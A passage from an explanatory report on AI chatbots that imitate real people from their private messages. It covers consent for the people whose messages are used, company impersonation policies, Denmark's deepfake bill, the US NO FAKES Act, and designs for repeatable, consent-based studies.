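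OpenAI replied that ChatGPT reads messages only when a user's request requires it, doesn't build an index of them, and stores its conversations on the user's computer by default. If the user stores a ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, any messages quoted in it are stored there too. These limits address some security worries, but they don't give the other people in the chats a say. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) adds that the plugin needs Full Disk Access, a broad permission to read files on the Mac, and that OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to iCloud Mail and Calendar in October.

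A tool that searches messages isn't a digital twin, although drafting replies in the user's name comes close to imitation. Search tools and digital twins both depend on the user's messages. For *Who are you?*, the author extracted his own Apple messages from the copy stored on his Mac, and these made up nearly a fifth of his archive.

He and his colleagues want messaging platforms to handle consent, since a platform could notify the other person, respect a refusal for a particular conversation and cut off access later. But a platform can't enforce any of this when a program reads the copy of the messages on somebody's computer. Asking permission in advance also can't work for messages already sent, so the researchers treat notice as the minimum and leave open whether access should require explicit consent.

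### Rules and laws on imitating real people

*IMPersona* warns that criminals could use imitations of this kind for fraud, for example by asking someone's family for money in that person's name.

The companies' rules differ on whether the imitated person's consent matters. In late 2025, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using someone's likeness without their consent in ways that could confuse people about what was authentic. Anthropic's prohibited using its models to convince people that they were talking to a human when they weren't. The imitated person's permission matters most under OpenAI's rule but makes no difference under Anthropic's, because the person being deceived is the one reading the messages. Read literally, a rule like Anthropic's would also forbid an experiment in which friends don't know that an AI is taking part, as in *Who are you?*, which used a Google model.

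New laws on digital likenesses mostly concern faces and voices. On 8 October 2026, Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance and voice without their consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the bill would protect all citizens and give artists' performances additional protection. Stampe hopes it will take effect at the new year. Someone had turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

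The bill follows a political agreement from June 2025 and has taken longer than planned. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, expected an earlier draft to take effect in July 2026. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, still described the rules as a draft on 1 June. The earlier version relied on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets people report illegal content to a platform and ask for its removal. Satire, parody and political criticism would remain legal unless they are misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe admits that this line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts.

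In April 2025, members of the US Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act, which would give every individual the right to authorise highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. Like the Danish bill, it isn't limited to celebrities.

Margaret would therefore gain some protection against a fake video or a cloned voice, but probably not against a chatbot that only writes like her. Neither measure would help the friends whose messages went into the chatbot, since it doesn't imitate them. *Who are you?* proposes a broader remedy, modelled on copyright takedown notices, that would let people demand the removal of an unauthorised imitation of themselves. They would first have to find out that it existed, which is harder with private messages than with a video on social media.

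### Making the tests repeatable

Researchers could repeat a test without publishing anyone's messages if each target kept a sealed archive on their own device, ran new models on it as they appeared, and sent back only the scores. The targets in *IMPersona* already did part of this when they processed their own data. If targets used models with downloadable weights, no company could withdraw those models later. But most commercial models run on the company's servers, so testing them would mean sending messages there. Outsiders would also have to trust the scores, and the people whose messages are in the archive would still need to consent.

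People should also be able to withdraw their consent. With retrieval, the target can delete a friend's messages from the searchable collection. This is harder with fine-tuning, which seems to copy style best, because the target has to discard the trained model and train another without those messages.

Shared protocols would let teams pool their results to make up for the small number of targets in each study. If 20 teams each tested five people with the same topics, time limits and controls, they would have 100 targets, and the eight-point margin in the earlier example would shrink to three points. The existing studies can't be combined this way because their judges answered different questions.

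Paid panels could bring in people who are neither students nor researchers, and other teams could reuse the data, as several have done with the survey answers in Twin-2K-500, a dataset for building digital twins. But a questionnaire mostly contains information about the person who fills it in, while a message archive also contains a lot of information about other people. A panel that collects conversations should therefore recruit whole groups of friends and use only the messages they have sent one another, with everyone's permission.

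Such a panel would have its own biases. Groups in which everyone consents are probably the ones with the least to hide, and people who know that researchers will use their messages may write more carefully. Payment could also pressure people into sharing things they later regret. *Who are you?* reports that even its author, who had chosen to do the study, found it emotionally hard to reread messages from former partners and from friends who had died.

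A panel of friends who keep their archives on their own devices still seems the best option, because it addresses both consent and repetition. It might not need many people, since each member of a group of eight could be the target once and judge the other seven. Thirteen groups would provide 104 targets with seven judges each, whereas ECHO needed at least 70 acquaintances to judge ten targets.
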